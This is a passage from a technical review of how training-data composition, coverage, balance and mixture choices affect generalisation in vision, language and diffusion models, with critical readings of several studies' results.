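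A low score on a new combination can therefore understate what a model has learned. The model may have recognised many features of the lion but still preferred an answer it associated with sketches. Even so, 36.9% is 7.4 points below the 44.3% achieved when the corpus also included sketches of the tested objects.

Kempf and colleagues go further and conclude that compositional generalisation can be weaker than generalisation to an unseen domain. The difference between 30.1% and 28.1% is weak evidence for this, since the standard deviations over three runs were 1.4 and 0.8 points. With clip art as the unseen style, the corresponding scores were 27.4% and 27.6%. When the starting corpus was a larger set of 12 million web images, the order reversed for both styles, perhaps because that corpus already contained many sketches and clip-art images. A safer conclusion is that partial coverage of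 a style can fail to help.

In the last two rows of the table, where the corpus already included sketches of the tested objects, adding other styles lowered accuracy from 50.3% to 44.3%. This is probably because the corpus had a fixed size, so adding other styles left fewer sketches. Variety did help when the corpus was missing relevant images.

### Where diversity did not help

The results for sketches are among the most favourable in the study. Kempf and colleagues repeated the experiment with each of the other styles as the unseen one:

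| Unseen style | Photographs only (%) | Other styles added (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Clip art | 20.3 | 27.4 |
| Infographics | 11.8 | 13.6 |
| Paintings | 34.1 | 33.8 |
| Doodles | 0.8 | 4.8 |

Other styles clearly helped with clip art, much as they did with sketches. They made no difference for paintings, perhaps because many paintings have nearly as much detail as photographs.

Generalisation clearly failed for doodles. A model trained on doodles of the 330 other objects, along with every other style, recognised 50.7% of doodles of those objects but only 1.7% of doodles of the 15 held-out ones. It had learned to recognise doodles, but could not combine this skill with what it had learned about lions from photographs.

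Kempf and colleagues first suspected the captions, because half of them named the style, as in "a doodle of a cat". Removing every mention of style brought the model's final representations of doodles closer to those of other images, but accuracy on the held-out objects fell to 0.7%. They then compared how the model internally processed the same object in different styles. Doodles shared fewer important neurons with the other styles than those styles shared with one another. They infer that generalisation requires the model to process different styles in the same way. This is plausible, but the evidence is correlational, because they did not change the amount of sharing and measure the effect on accuracy.

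They also trained ordinary classifiers on the same mixtures of images. Diversity helped the classifiers too, but CLIP consistently did better. This qualifies Fang and colleagues' finding that language adds nothing to robustness. Kempf and colleagues suggest that rich captions may explain the difference.

### Is the generalisation an illusion?

In the abstract of *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024), Mayilvahanan and colleagues write that web-scale training "merely creates the illusion" of generalising to new domains. The evidence better supports the milder claim on their project page, that renditions in the training data significantly influence CLIP's performance on renditions.

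CLIP's training data included sketches, so people were arguably misled when they read its original scores on sketches as evidence of generalisation to an unseen domain. Removing that domain from the training data cut accuracy on renditions by more than half, and effective robustness on them fell most of the way to that of ImageNet models.

But a model trained on natural images still scored 17.81% on renditions, while guessing would have scored at most 0.5% on any of the seven tests. Misclassified images in its training data may account for some of that score. They are a less likely explanation for the mixing experiment, where natural images greatly reduced the number of renditions a model needed. Kempf and colleagues' 30.1% on sketches is further evidence of transfer, although their starting photographs also included some images in other styles.

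Renditions in the training data also cannot explain all of CLIP's robustness. On ObjectNet and two other tests of natural images, the model trained on LAION-Natural had as much effective robustness as models trained on ordinary web data. The cause may be the variety of web photographs, or the web may contain many photographs like those in the tests, which would be another kind of domain contamination.

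In these experiments, leaving a domain out of the training data therefore limited transfer to that domain substantially but didn't prevent it. The results don't establish an upper limit on transfer, since a larger or more varied set of photographs might still produce a model that does well on drawings.

### Larger and newer models

The LAION experiments used CLIP models of only one size, about 150 million parameters, and did not test whether larger models transfer better. Mayilvahanan and colleagues expect the result to hold for larger corpora because the ratio between the models stayed steady, but their largest corpus had 57 million images, compared with 400 million for the original CLIP. Kempf and colleagues used several types of image network, but with smaller corpora of about half a million to 10 million images.

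The effect of removing a domain also depends on which domain it is. Photographs and drawings are unusually easy to separate, and the boundary in the LAION study depends on texture. Removing satellite images or medical scans might have a larger or smaller effect. The results for paintings and doodles show how much transfer can vary between styles.

As training corpora grow, domains that they lack become harder to find. *OODBench* (2026), a set of tests for models that combine images and language, assumes that the boundary between familiar and unfamiliar data is now poorly defined. *LAION-C* (2025) instead distorts images in new, artificial ways that are unlikely to appear on web pages. Such tests can show whether a finished model handles strange inputs but, unlike retraining, cannot show what it would have done without a particular part of its data.

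No study appears to have removed a whole visual style from the training data of a recent large model. The closest experiment from 2026 removes individual concepts. *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* (Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues, 2026) used LLaVA-1.5, a 7-billion-parameter model designed in 2023. In this model, a small component called an adapter converts the output of an image network into input for a language model. The researchers used an image network trained only to classify ImageNet photographs, so it already recognised objects such as pizzas and umbrellas, and the language model already knew the words for them. They removed several of these concepts from the paired images and text used to connect the two.

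When asked what was in a picture, the resulting model named the held-out concept 21.5% of the time, compared with 87.3% for a model trained on all the pairs. In one example, the first model described a pizza as a large, round pie. For a much smaller system, with 210 million parameters, the figures were 1.2% and 84.0%. Training on a concept separately in images and in text was evidently not enough for either system to connect the two reliably.

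Gideoni and colleagues attribute the failure to lasting differences between how images and language represent the world, which they expect to find in larger models too. However, the larger system did better without the missing pairs, though it also differed from the smaller one in design and training. A shortcut like the one Kempf and colleagues found may also have contributed. A model that never had to output "pizza" during this training may not use the word even when it has the information to do so. The model called a pizza a round pie, which suggests that it had at least some of that information.

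## Uneven and incomplete combinations in synthetic data

Since researchers can rarely be sure that a combination of concepts never appeared in a web corpus, many build small artificial corpora. If a corpus consists of pictures of ten shapes in ten colours, there are 100 possible combinations. A researcher who leaves out red triangles knows that the model was never trained on one. The researcher can also change which combinations appear while keeping every colour and shape equally common, which is almost impossible with web pages.

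### Which icon goes on top

Chang and colleagues suspected that skewed data caused DALL·E 3's mistakes with unusual combinations. They tested this idea on pictures of one icon above another, using sets of 30 to 90 icons and captions of the form "a cat is on top of a dog". They used diffusion models, which generate an image by removing noise step by step. They first trained each model to draw every icon on its own, then trained it on some of the pairs and tested it on the rest.

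The obvious measure of such a corpus is its coverage, the share of all possible pairs that it contains. Chang and colleagues argue that coverage misses something important, which is whether each icon appears in each position. They propose two other measures. Completeness is the share of concepts that appear in a position, averaged over positions:

Completeness = Σ_p P(p) · (number of concepts seen in position p) / (number of concepts)

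Balance measures how evenly each concept is spread over the positions. It uses entropy, which is zero if a concept always appears in the same position and highest if it appears equally often in all of them:

Balance = Σ_c P(c) · [ −Σ_p P(p | c) · log P(p | c) ] / log M

P(p) is the share of all icon placements that are in position p, P(c) is the share that show concept c, and P(p | c) is the share of concept c's placements that are in position p. M is the number of positions, and dividing by log M puts the result between 0 and 1.

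Here are three tiny corpora made from three icons, which allow six possible images.

| Images in the corpus | Coverage | Completeness | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat over dog, cat over mouse, dog over mouse | 50% | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| The same three, plus mouse over cat | 67% | 1 | 0.94 |
| Cat over dog, dog over mouse, mouse over cat | 50% | 1 | 1 |

In the first corpus, two of the three icons appear on top and two at the bottom, so completeness is 2/3. The cat is always on top and the mouse always at the bottom, so both have an entropy of 0. The dog appears once in each position, so its entropy is 1, the maximum. Each icon accounts for a third of the placements, so balance is 1/3.

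Adding mouse over cat puts every icon in both positions. The cat and the mouse now each appear twice in one position and once in the other, which gives each an entropy of 0.92, and each accounts for three of the eight placements. Balance is 3/8 × 0.92 + 3/8 × 0.92 + 2/8 × 1, or about 0.94. The third corpus has the same coverage as the first but is perfectly complete and balanced.

Positions can also be grammatical, such as subject and object. "A cat is on top of a dog" and "a dog is at the bottom of a cat" describe the same picture, but the cat is the subject of the first sentence and the object of the second. A corpus can therefore have skewed captions and perfectly even pictures, or the reverse. Chang and colleagues varied one kind of skew at a time and kept the other measures perfect.

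Accuracy on new pairs suffered most when some icons never appeared in one of the positions in the training pictures. It never reached 100%, and with small sets of icons it levelled off below 50%. When every icon appeared in both positions but unevenly, accuracy rose as the balance improved, and having more icons made up for much of the unevenness. Except with the smallest sets, models trained on skewed captions eventually drew nearly all the new pairs correctly, but only some time after they had mastered the training pairs.

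Skew in this experiment could therefore either slow generalisation or limit how far it went. The limit is less certain than the slowing, because the researchers stopped training once accuracy had not improved for 100 passes through the data, so they would have missed any later rise.

Coverage was a poor predictor of accuracy. One corpus gave better results than four others with much higher coverage, and the complete and balanced corpora gave perfect accuracy with any number of icons, even though the researchers had deliberately kept their coverage low.

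One weakness of the comparison is that the test changes with the corpus. In the first row of the table, all three left-out images put the cat at the bottom or the mouse on top, where the model has never seen them. In the third row, every left-out image is a new pairing of icons in familiar places. Models trained on incomplete corpora were therefore given a harder test. The results show that a model has difficulty putting an icon somewhere new, but they are weaker evidence about whether an incomplete corpus also makes a model worse at pairing icons in familiar places.

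Chang and colleagues repeated the experiment with 308 photographs of 15 household objects side by side. The table gives the results for skewed pictures, with coverage between 44% and 50% throughout.

| Completeness of the two sides (%) | Balance (%) | Accuracy on new pairs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 and 50 | 63 | 18.8 |
| 80 and 73 | 77 | 19.5 |
| 87 and 87 | 75 | 25.9 |
| 100 and 100 | 73 | 10.2 |
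| 100 and 100 | 88 | 28.5 |
| 100 and 100 | 100 | 48.6 |

The paper describes the trend as consistent, but the fourth row has the lowest accuracy despite full completeness. Balance seems to matter more than completeness here, though some of the differences may be noise because there are so few photographs. The most common error, found in 42% of the images examined, was drawing the right objects in the wrong order.

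The design of the image network also contributed to failures. The first icon experiments failed unexpectedly until the researchers gave the network explicit information about position, which most open-source diffusion models lacked. Without it, a model trained on a complete and balanced corpus with low coverage had trouble learning even the training pairs.

### More images or more combinations

A developer with a fixed budget can collect more pictures of familiar combinations or look for new ones. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2025) compares these options for image classifiers. Each picture has two labelled attributes, such as colour and shape, with n possible values each. Every value appears in k combinations during training, and the models are tested on the remaining combinations.

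When each attribute had three values and each value appeared in only one combination, quadrupling the number of images hardly helped. The models were almost perfect on familiar combinations, but their accuracy on new ones stayed 60 to 80 points lower. Uselis and colleagues conclude that more data of the same kind does not solve the problem. This is an extreme case, however. If every heart in training is red and every red thing is a heart, the model cannot learn from the data whether the label "red" refers to the colour or the shape, even if more red hearts are added.

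The experiments that varied k are more informative. Accuracy on new combinations was at chance when training covered less than a tenth of the grid, 60% to 80% at moderate coverage, and above 90% on most datasets when training covered more than three quarters. These figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers deliberately chose checkpoints by their scores on the test itself, to give the models the best chance of succeeding.

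They also looked at how the models represented the images. At high coverage, the representation of a combination was close to a sum of two parts:

u(colour, shape) = u(colour) + u(shape)

If a model represents each combination as exactly the sum of its parts, it can work out combinations it has never seen. For example, the representation of a blue circle is that of a blue square, plus that of a red circle, minus that of a red square. Uselis and colleagues prove that two combinations per value are then enough for a linear classifier to get every other combination right. The proof also requires the parts to be linearly independent, which is impossible when there are too many values for the number of dimensions in the representation. The combinations must also link all the values together, which they don't if red and blue appear only with circles and squares, and green and yellow only with stars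 and hearts.

The paper's own models needed far more than two combinations per value because they first had to learn representations of this kind. CLIP and other pretrained models had these representations in part, and scored above 90% on some attributes but much lower on others.

In web data, some concepts are rare and some combinations of concepts are missing. Jeong, Uselis and colleagues (2026) separated these two problems in *When Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generate Multiple Objects?* They trained diffusion models of about 90 million parameters on simple three-dimensional scenes. The three tasks were to draw a sphere and a cube in given colours, to place one sphere at a given angle from another, and to draw between one and ten spheres.

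The experiments on rarity used data in which some colours, angles or numbers were much more common than others, in proportions modelled on web captions, but nothing was left out. Accuracy on colours and angles stayed above 90%, even with 2,000 images. Counting was less stable. The models could memorise 2,000 images and count correctly, but failed with 10,000 or 50,000 and recovered with 100,000. Skew may have made this somewhat worse, but scene complexity mattered more. Restricting the spheres to a simple grid greatly improved counting, and adding objects to the colour and angle tasks made them harder.

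To study missing combinations, Jeong and colleagues kept everything equally common and removed up to eight of the ten diagonals from a grid of 100 combinations. Accuracy on the missing combinations fell as they removed more, most steeply for angles and least for colours. When half the grid was missing, wrong colours were close to the right colour, such as red or blue in place of purple, and wrong counts were usually off by one, but errors on angles showed no clear pattern. In a version with realistic objects that partly hid one another, models asked for an unfamiliar pair often drew only one object.

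Chang and colleagues, however, found that imbalance lowered accuracy on new combinations. Jeong and colleagues tested its effect only on combinations that the models had seen.

The two studies seem to disagree about coverage. Removing whole diagonals leaves every colour equally common on spheres and on cubes, so completeness and balance stay perfect, but accuracy still fell as coverage decreased. The results may differ because a model needs examples of each concept with a certain number of partners, and the same coverage provides more partners when there are more concepts. Covering 10% of the pairs gives each of 90 icons about nine partners in each position, while covering 20% of a ten-by-ten grid gives each colour two.

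Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*, provide some support for this. They trained small diffusion models on about 15,000 images each to draw shapes in given colours, and varied how many colours each shape appeared in. Accuracy on new combinations was near 40% with two colours per shape on average, between 59% and 100% with four, and 100% with six or more. *How can embedding models bind concepts?* (2026) reports a related pattern for small models similar to CLIP. With 400 possible objects, the models had to be trained on about half of them to recognise the others, but with 2,500 or more, about 30% was enough.

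Sethi and colleagues also kept the total number of images fixed and found that accuracy rose as they included more combinations, even though each combination then had fewer images. Adding images of the same combinations gave no consistent gain. Jeong and colleagues, by contrast, found that larger datasets raised accuracy on missing combinations. Their scenes were more complex, so their models may have had more to learn from extra examples.

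Greater coverage helped with most pairs of attributes. When Sethi and colleagues trained models on position and size together, accuracy on size rose from 46% at 25% coverage to nearly 100% at 75%. The exception was shape with number, where the models drew the right shape only 10% of the time even at 75% coverage. Most of these pictures had touching objects, which the automatic scoring counted as one object, so the score may understate what the models had learned.

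Values outside the training range were harder than new combinations. Models trained on circles with a radius of 5 to 20 pixels could draw circles with a radius of up to about 24 pixels, but reliably failed at 27 pixels and above. Increasing the training set from 10,000 to 80,000 images did not extend this range.

When examples are scarce, training on fewer combinations can work better. In *Diagnosing Compositional Generalization in Sequential Robot Tasks* (2026), robots followed instructions made of several steps. When demonstrations were limited, using a small, carefully chosen set of instructions worked better than spreading the same number of demonstrations across all the instructions. Covering pairs of steps could be enough for the robots to carry out longer sequences they had never seen.

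### Commands and string functions

An early text example uses SCAN, a test in which a model translates commands such as "walk twice" into actions such as WALK WALK. In one version, the training data contains "jump" only by itself, and the model is then tested on commands such as "jump twice". Standard models had scored close to zero, which many researchers took as a sign that the task needed a different architecture. Patel, Bhattamishra and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Compositional Generalization Abilities of Neural Sequence Models*, changed the data instead. The original training set has only three other verbs, so they added invented ones that follow the same rules, without enlarging the set. With enough verbs, standard models handled "jump" almost perfectly. Even 2,000 examples could be enough, compared with 13,200 in the original set.

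The distribution of examples across verbs also mattered. In a heavily skewed version, 10% of the verbs had 500 longer commands each, 30% had ten, and the rest had one. Models did poorly on "jump" in this version, but did well when the distribution was only mildly uneven. A verb that appears in only one longer command evidently does little to help the model learn the rule. Patel and colleagues also found that the internal representation of "jump" moved closer to those of the other verbs as the number of verbs grew, which may be why the model began to treat it like them.

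In text, a new combination can still amount to a familiar task. In *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026) trained small models to apply sequences of functions to strings of letters. One function sorts the letters and another returns the most common letter. Their order doesn't affect the result, so a model that has learned to apply them in one order can already solve the other. When the researchers removed all such overlaps between training and test, the scores of models trained only on final answers dropped to near zero on new sequences. Researchers who control every combination therefore still have to check that the held-out ones require something new.

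Pruthi and colleagues also varied how often each function appeared at each position in the sequence. The more these frequencies differed between the training and test sets, the worse the models did, even when training included the intermediate steps. Incomplete pictures had a similar effect on the icon models, where the positions were in an image instead of a sequence.

### The same fact in different contexts

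A fact and the text around it also form a combination. Someone's birthplace might appear only in encyclopedia entries, or in letters, interviews and news stories as well. In *Facts in Stats*, Behnia, Deora and Thrampoulidis (2025) studied this with 100 invented facts, each a pair of tokens such as a name and a place. They inserted the pairs into meaningless background text from ten templates. A template sets the statistical pattern of the background tokens, the positions of the two fact tokens, or both.

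Each fact appeared in one to nine of the ten templates. Every fact and every template appeared about equally often overall, so only the combinations changed. The test measured whether a very small transformer, given the first half of a sequence with the first token of a fact in it, produced the fact's second token in the second half.

In familiar templates, the model eventually recalled every fact, though it took longer when facts appeared in more templates. When the positions of the fact tokens varied, facts that had appeared in only one or two templates mostly failed to transfer to unfamiliar ones, and longer training did not help. If the positions were always the same, low variety did little more than delay transfer, presumably because the model could rely on position to find the fact.

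The best amount of variety also depended on how long the model was trained. After about 3,000 steps, facts written in an intermediate number of templates transferred best. By 16,000 steps, facts written in the most templates had caught up. A short experiment could therefore lead a developer to choose too little variety for a long run.

Behnia and colleagues then tested whether the model trained on low-variety data lacked the capacity to generalise or had learned a poor solution. They took a model trained on varied data, froze everything except its last layer, and retrained that layer from scratch on low-variety data. The model still generalised perfectly, but its performance fell when they unfroze the rest and continued training on the same data. The model could therefore represent a good solution, but training on low-variety data did not reach it and could even lead away from it. This suggests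 that the limit comes from the training process, and a different training method might avoid it.

### Learning a task from the prompt

Through in-context learning, models can also pick up a new task from a few examples in the prompt, without any change to their parameters. *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* (Azizian and Hasan, 2026) presents a theory of how this ability depends on the mix of tasks in pretraining. In the theory, a task is a list of numbers θ, such as the coefficients of a linear formula. Pretraining draws N tasks from a distribution π and generates a sequence of T data points for each. The model learns to predict the next point from the previous ones.

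The question is whether π should have heavy tails, meaning that tasks far from the average are fairly common. The theory makes these assumptions:

- **Tails.** The average of ‖θ‖^q is finite for some whole number q of at least 2. Heavier tails mean a smaller q.
- **Dependence.** Changing one data point has a limited effect on later ones, measured by B_T, and changing the task has a limited effect on the data, measured by A_T.
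- **Smoothness.** Changing one data point has a limited effect on the model's predictions, measured by L_T. The loss and the noise in the data are also well behaved.
- **Optimal prediction.** For the second result below, the model makes the best possible prediction given π and the prompt, and π gives the true task θ* a density above zero. The data also meet some mild regularity conditions.

The first result concerns the generalisation gap, the difference between the average loss on new tasks drawn from π and the loss on the training tasks. With probability at least 1 − δ,

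gap ≤ C · L_T · √T · (1 + A_T · √T + B_T · T) / (δ^(1/q) · √N)

This version applies when δ is below N · e^(−q). For larger δ, the factor 1/δ^(1/q) becomes (log 1/δ)^(3/2). The bound falls as the number of tasks grows and rises when data points depend strongly on one another or the tails are heavy. For example, with 1,000 tasks and δ = 0.01, 1/δ^(1/q) is about 1.6 if q is 10 and 10 if q is 2. C also depends on q, so this factor is only part of q's effect on the bound.

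The second result concerns how well the model identifies the task from T examples:

expected error ≤ (1 + ρ) / ((1 − ρ) · T) · log(1/π(θ*)) + terms of order (log T)/T

The error is a statistical distance between the data that the true task produces and the data expected from the tasks to which the model assigns high probability. ρ is a constant between 0 and 1 that determines which distance is used. The bound falls as the prompt gets longer and is higher when the true task was improbable in pretraining. If θ* is a single number ten standard deviations from the average, log(1/π(θ*)) is about 51 under a normal distribution and about 10 under a heavy-tailed Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom and the same variance. The first term therefore takes about five times as many examples to reach the same size under the normal distribution.

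Heavy tails should thus help with unusual tasks but require more training tasks. Both results are upper limits on error, and a higher limit does not prove a higher error. Azizian and Hasan also ran experiments, training transformers on linear formulas. With an unlimited supply of tasks, lighter tails worked better for tasks near the average and heavier tails for tasks far from it. With few training tasks, heavy tails lost their advantage. In a separate experiment, cutting the number of tasks from 5,000 to 500 tripled the error on sequences with strong long-range dependence but hardly changed it on sequences with weak dependence.

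"Generalisation" here means performance on new tasks from the same distribution, whereas most of this literature uses it to mean performance on unfamiliar inputs. The second result, where uneven data can help, is closer to that usual meaning. A corpus with a long tail of rare tasks might prepare a model for unusual requests better than one limited to common tasks. SCAN's skewed version took examples away from most verbs to give them to a few, so it is not a counterexample.

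### From ten colours to the web

Chang and colleagues also scored real captions from Flickr30k, a collection of captioned photographs. The captions about one thing above another have a visual completeness of 0.67 and a balance of 0.36, almost the same as the first corpus of cats, dogs and mice. Only about a third of the 3,003 concepts appear in both positions. The researchers had to cut the list to 872 concepts to get full completeness, and balance rose only to 0.38.

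These scores depend on the list of concepts, and a web corpus has no agreed list. A concept that appears only once cannot be in two positions, so a long list full of rare nouns will score low regardless of the pictures. Merging "spaniel" and "terrier" into "dog" would raise completeness without changing any photographs. Nobody knows which list, if any, matches the units in which a model learns.

There are also too many combinations to check. The 4,029 concepts that Udandarao and colleagues counted form about 8 million pairs and 11 billion groups of three, so a corpus of 400 million images could show only a small fraction of the groups even if it never repeated one. The gaps are also systematic. Uselis and colleagues found that "melted apple" appears rarely or never in LAION-400M, presumably because apples don't melt. Artificial experiments usually leave out combinations that are no stranger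 than the ones they include, so they may make missing combinations look easier to handle than they would be in practice.

However, most of these experiments start from random parameters, so the models learn only from a small synthetic dataset. A model trained on the web can also use what it learned from the rest of its corpus, which may be why CLIP did so well on new combinations of objects in Wiedemer and colleagues' tests. The thresholds from grids of colours and shapes, such as six partners or 75% coverage, are therefore unlikely to hold for web data.

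The advantage of variety over repetition is more likely to carry over, because it appears with images, commands and facts, and in several kinds of model. But adding a few more combinations may not be enough, as Kempf and colleagues found with sketches.

Sethi and colleagues asked eight pretrained commercial image generators for objects of a given size and number. None followed the requested size, and the best drew the right number 58% of the time. These failures look like those in the artificial experiments, but we can't tell whether missing combinations caused them without knowing which sizes and numbers the training captions described.

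## Changing the proportions and order of data sources

Developers decide how much of the training data comes from code, books or general web pages, although they can't control every combination of concepts within it. Researchers test these choices by changing one source's share and training a new model. This changes thousands of concepts, styles and combinations at once, so the result rarely shows which features of the source mattered.

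### Code in place of language, or on top of it

Programs combine the same functions and variable names in new ways, so training on code might help a model handle new combinations elsewhere. Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen tested this in *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?* They trained models of 374 million parameters on mixtures of web text and public code, with five random seeds for each mixture. In the competitive design, code replaced some of the language data. In the additive design, they added code to a fixed amount of language data, and they also trained comparison models on the same total number of tokens from language alone.

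One test of compositional generalisation had the models translate sentences into logical formulas after fine-tuning. In the fine-tuning sentences, phrases like "on the mat" described only the object of the verb, but in the test they described the subject. The models were also fine-tuned to turn active sentences into passive ones. Without fine-tuning, they answered questions from BigBench, a collection of 204 varied tasks.

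The researchers fitted straight lines to accuracy against the share of code in the corpus. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, that these lines predict when code goes from 0% to 50% of the corpus.

| Task | Code replaces language | Code added to language |
|---|---|---|
| Formulas for new sentence structures | +7 | +8 |
| Five-digit arithmetic | +6 | +20 |
| Passive sentences | −21 | −13 |
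| Meaning of a shared word part | −5 | −2 |
| General knowledge | −4 | −5 |

With half the corpus made up of code, the fitted accuracy on formulas is 24%, compared with 15% for the same number of tokens from language alone, so extra training does not explain the gain. Better bracket matching does not explain it either, since code did not generally improve that. The models seem to have become better at putting familiar pieces in new places. But 24% is low, and accuracy on new structures stayed near zero in a version of the test with more complicated formulas.

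For arithmetic, the regression results include no language-only comparison, so the gain in the additive design may come partly from longer training. In the competitive design, accuracy peaked when code made up 40% to 50% of the corpus and then tended to fall, presumably because too little language data was left.

Accuracy on passive sentences fell as the share of code rose in the additive design, where the amount of language data was fixed, so a loss of language data cannot explain the fall. The fitted accuracy in that design is 82% with language alone and 64% when half the data is code. However, the results vary a lot around the fitted lines. Petty and colleagues list an R² of 1.000 for one flat line, which would explain none of the variation. This suggests that their R² column gives the share of variation left unexplained. If so, the share of code explains about 28% of the variation on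 passive sentences in the competitive design and only 3% in the additive one.

The losses on BigBench also need some caution, because the researchers searched for tasks on which accuracy fell as code increased, and with so many tasks a few would show a decline by chance. To check the whole benchmark, they compared the slopes of accuracy against code share with those they got after shuffling the code shares. On multiple-choice tasks in the competitive design, the real slopes were more spread out than the shuffled ones (p = 0.0002) and their upper quartile was higher (p = 0.006), but their average was not significantly different. The paper's conclusion that code tends to improve performance in aggregate is therefore too strong, since code made the models better at some tasks and worse at others.

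### Age, filters and variety

In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023), Longpre, Yauney and colleagues reported one of the first large experiments of this kind. They trained 28 models, each with 1.5 billion parameters, varying when the text was collected, how strictly it was filtered and which sources it came from.

The clearest numbers are for data age. The table, from Longpre and colleagues' poster, gives fine-tuned models' accuracy (%) on tests from three different years.

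| Pretraining text from | Tests from 2012 | Tests from 2018 | Tests from 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 82.7 | 71.5 | 74.9 |
| 2016 | 80.4 | 72.6 | 76.0 |
| 2019 | 80.2 | 73.4 | 75.9 |
| 2022 | 79.4 | 71.0 | 76.8 |

Training on newer text can lower scores on older tests. On the 2012 tests, the model trained on text from 2022 scored 3.3 points lower than the one trained on text from 2013. In eight of the ten test years on the poster, the text closest in time gave the best or joint-best score. These scores are averages over fine-tuning data from different years, so fine-tuning did not remove the effect.

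No filter was best for everything. Longpre and colleagues found a trade-off between scores on standard benchmarks and the risk of toxic output. They also mention a second trade-off in their conclusion, between avoiding toxic output and recognising it. They could not predict a filter's effects from the characteristics of the text. Filtering out hazardous knowledge carries the same risk of side effects.

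Mixing varied sources, such as books and web pages, was broadly beneficial, which is some evidence that wider coverage helps. But removing a source can also shrink the corpus. Petty and colleagues point out that Longpre and colleagues did not keep the amount of data fixed when they removed code and found that question answering got worse.

### Small models as stand-ins

Developers cannot afford to train a full-size model on every candidate corpus, so they usually train small proxy models and assume that the corpus that works best for the small models will also work best for the large one.

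Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025), in *Small-to-Large Generalization*, tested this assumption with ten corpora. Six were samples of ordinary text, such as Wikipedia or books, and automatic selection methods had produced the other four. The researchers trained models of different sizes on each corpus and measured their loss on six test sets. Across the ten corpora, the losses of a 57-million-parameter model correlated strongly with those of a 760-million-parameter model, although the small one trained with 175 times less compute. (An appendix describes what seems to be the same comparison with an 82-million-parameter model and a factor of 85.)

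The small models could be good guides even when their accuracy was no better than chance. Their loss still falls whenever the right answer becomes a little more probable, whereas accuracy doesn't improve until the model ranks that answer first.

The correlation was weaker only on two question-answering tests, SQuAD and TriviaQA, for the smallest models, which were trained with 370 times less compute than the large model. When Khaddaj and colleagues used proxies to select individual training examples for the large model, the benefit started to shrink when the proxies used only about four times less compute.

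One of their ten corpora consisted of examples chosen because they hurt performance. Corpora this different are easy to rank, but developers often have to choose between versions of the same corpus. In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) compared 23 corpora that differed in their sources, filters or removal of duplicates. They ranked the corpora with a 125-million-parameter model, and then with a 1-billion-parameter model whose training settings they had tuned separately for each corpus. When the smaller model was trained at a common learning rate, its ranking disagreed badly with the larger model's. In one case, a slightly higher learning rate reversed the order of two versions of the same corpus.

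They explain this by approximating the effect of a single training step on the test loss:

change in loss ≈ −η · a + (η²/2) · b

Here η is the learning rate, a measures how well the training gradient lines up with the test gradient, and b measures how sharply the test loss curves along the step. In an invented example, corpus A has a = 3 and b = 20, and corpus B has a = 2 and b = 5. At η = 0.01, A lowers the test loss by 0.029 and B by 0.020. At η = 0.2, A lowers it by 0.2 and B by 0.3, so the order is reversed.

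Wang and colleagues recommend training proxy models with a tiny learning rate, which raised the rank correlation between proxy and full-size results above 0.95. But the method only ranks corpora, mostly by validation loss, and doesn't estimate how large an effect would be in the full-size model. Proxy models trained this way have barely learned anything, so they also seem poorly suited to detecting effects on unfamiliar inputs.

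### Repeats that grow with the budget

A small experiment usually trains on fewer tokens as well as with fewer parameters. This causes a problem if a good source is scarce, because a longer run has to repeat it more. The number of passes through the source is

passes = h · T / n

where h is the source's share of the training tokens, T is the total number of training tokens and n is the number of tokens in the source.

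*Repetition Mismatch* (Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues, 2026) mixed ordinary web text with WikiText, a set of high-quality Wikipedia articles with about 117 million tokens. For each training length, it looked for the share of WikiText that gave the lowest loss on held-out WikiText. The table shows the results for a model with 1.17 billion parameters, along with the number of passes the formula gives.

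| Training tokens | Passes if all the text were WikiText | Best share of WikiText | Passes at that share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 234 million | 2 | 100% | 2.0 |
| 468 million | 4 | 70% | 2.8 |
| 935 million | 8 | 30% | 2.4 |
| 1.87 billion | 16 | 30% | 4.8 |
| 3.74 billion | 32 | 15% | 4.8 |

A developer who chose the mixture that did best in the shortest run would train only on WikiText, and would repeat it 32 times in the longest run. The best number of passes over WikiText changes much less with run length than its best share of the mixture does. Muennighoff and colleagues had earlier found that up to about four passes over the same text are roughly as good as new text, and that further passes help less.

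The remedy is to shrink the source in proportion to the run. For a run one sixteenth as long, the researchers kept only a sixteenth of WikiText, or 7.3 million tokens. At a 15% share, the run of 234 million tokens then makes 4.8 passes over this subset, the same number as in the full run. With this change, the best share of WikiText in the short run was 5%, which is 10 percentage points from the true best of 15%, compared with an error of 85 points without the change.

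Zhou and colleagues call the result near-optimal, but this overstates it. A 5% share is a third of the right amount, and in the full run even a 10% share was significantly worse than 15%. The method avoided a huge error but did not find the best mixture. Fitting a trend to four ordinary runs of different lengths came within 1.4 points, but for each mixture tested, those runs together used 94% as many tokens as the full run.

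The method also failed for a model with 30 million parameters, which did best with about 24 passes through WikiText. A sixteenth of the source evidently gave it too little distinct text to learn from. "Best" here means best at predicting more WikiText, and a model meant for other uses might need a different mixture. The problem still matters in practice because developers repeat scarce sources, as Olmo 3's developers did with mathematical web pages.

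### Mixture choice as a treatment effect

The best mixture may also depend on the quality of the text available. In *CausalMix*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) try to account for this by estimating a conditional average treatment effect, the average effect of a mixture across training runs that draw on similar pools of text.

They fine-tuned a model of about 500 million parameters 512 times, so their evidence is about fine-tuning and may not apply to pretraining. For each run, they sampled a pool from a public dataset and scored its difficulty, complexity and writing style. They then drew random shares for five domains (code, mathematics, knowledge, instruction following and safety) and trained on 100,000 examples in those proportions. Their model of the results is

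E[Y | x, Z] ≈ g(x) + θ(x) · Z, with Z = log(T + ε)

Y is the average benchmark score, x describes the pool, and T is the list of five shares. The small constant ε keeps the logarithm finite when a share is zero. The function g(x) is a baseline that depends on the pool, and θ(x) contains one coefficient per domain, which can also depend on the pool.

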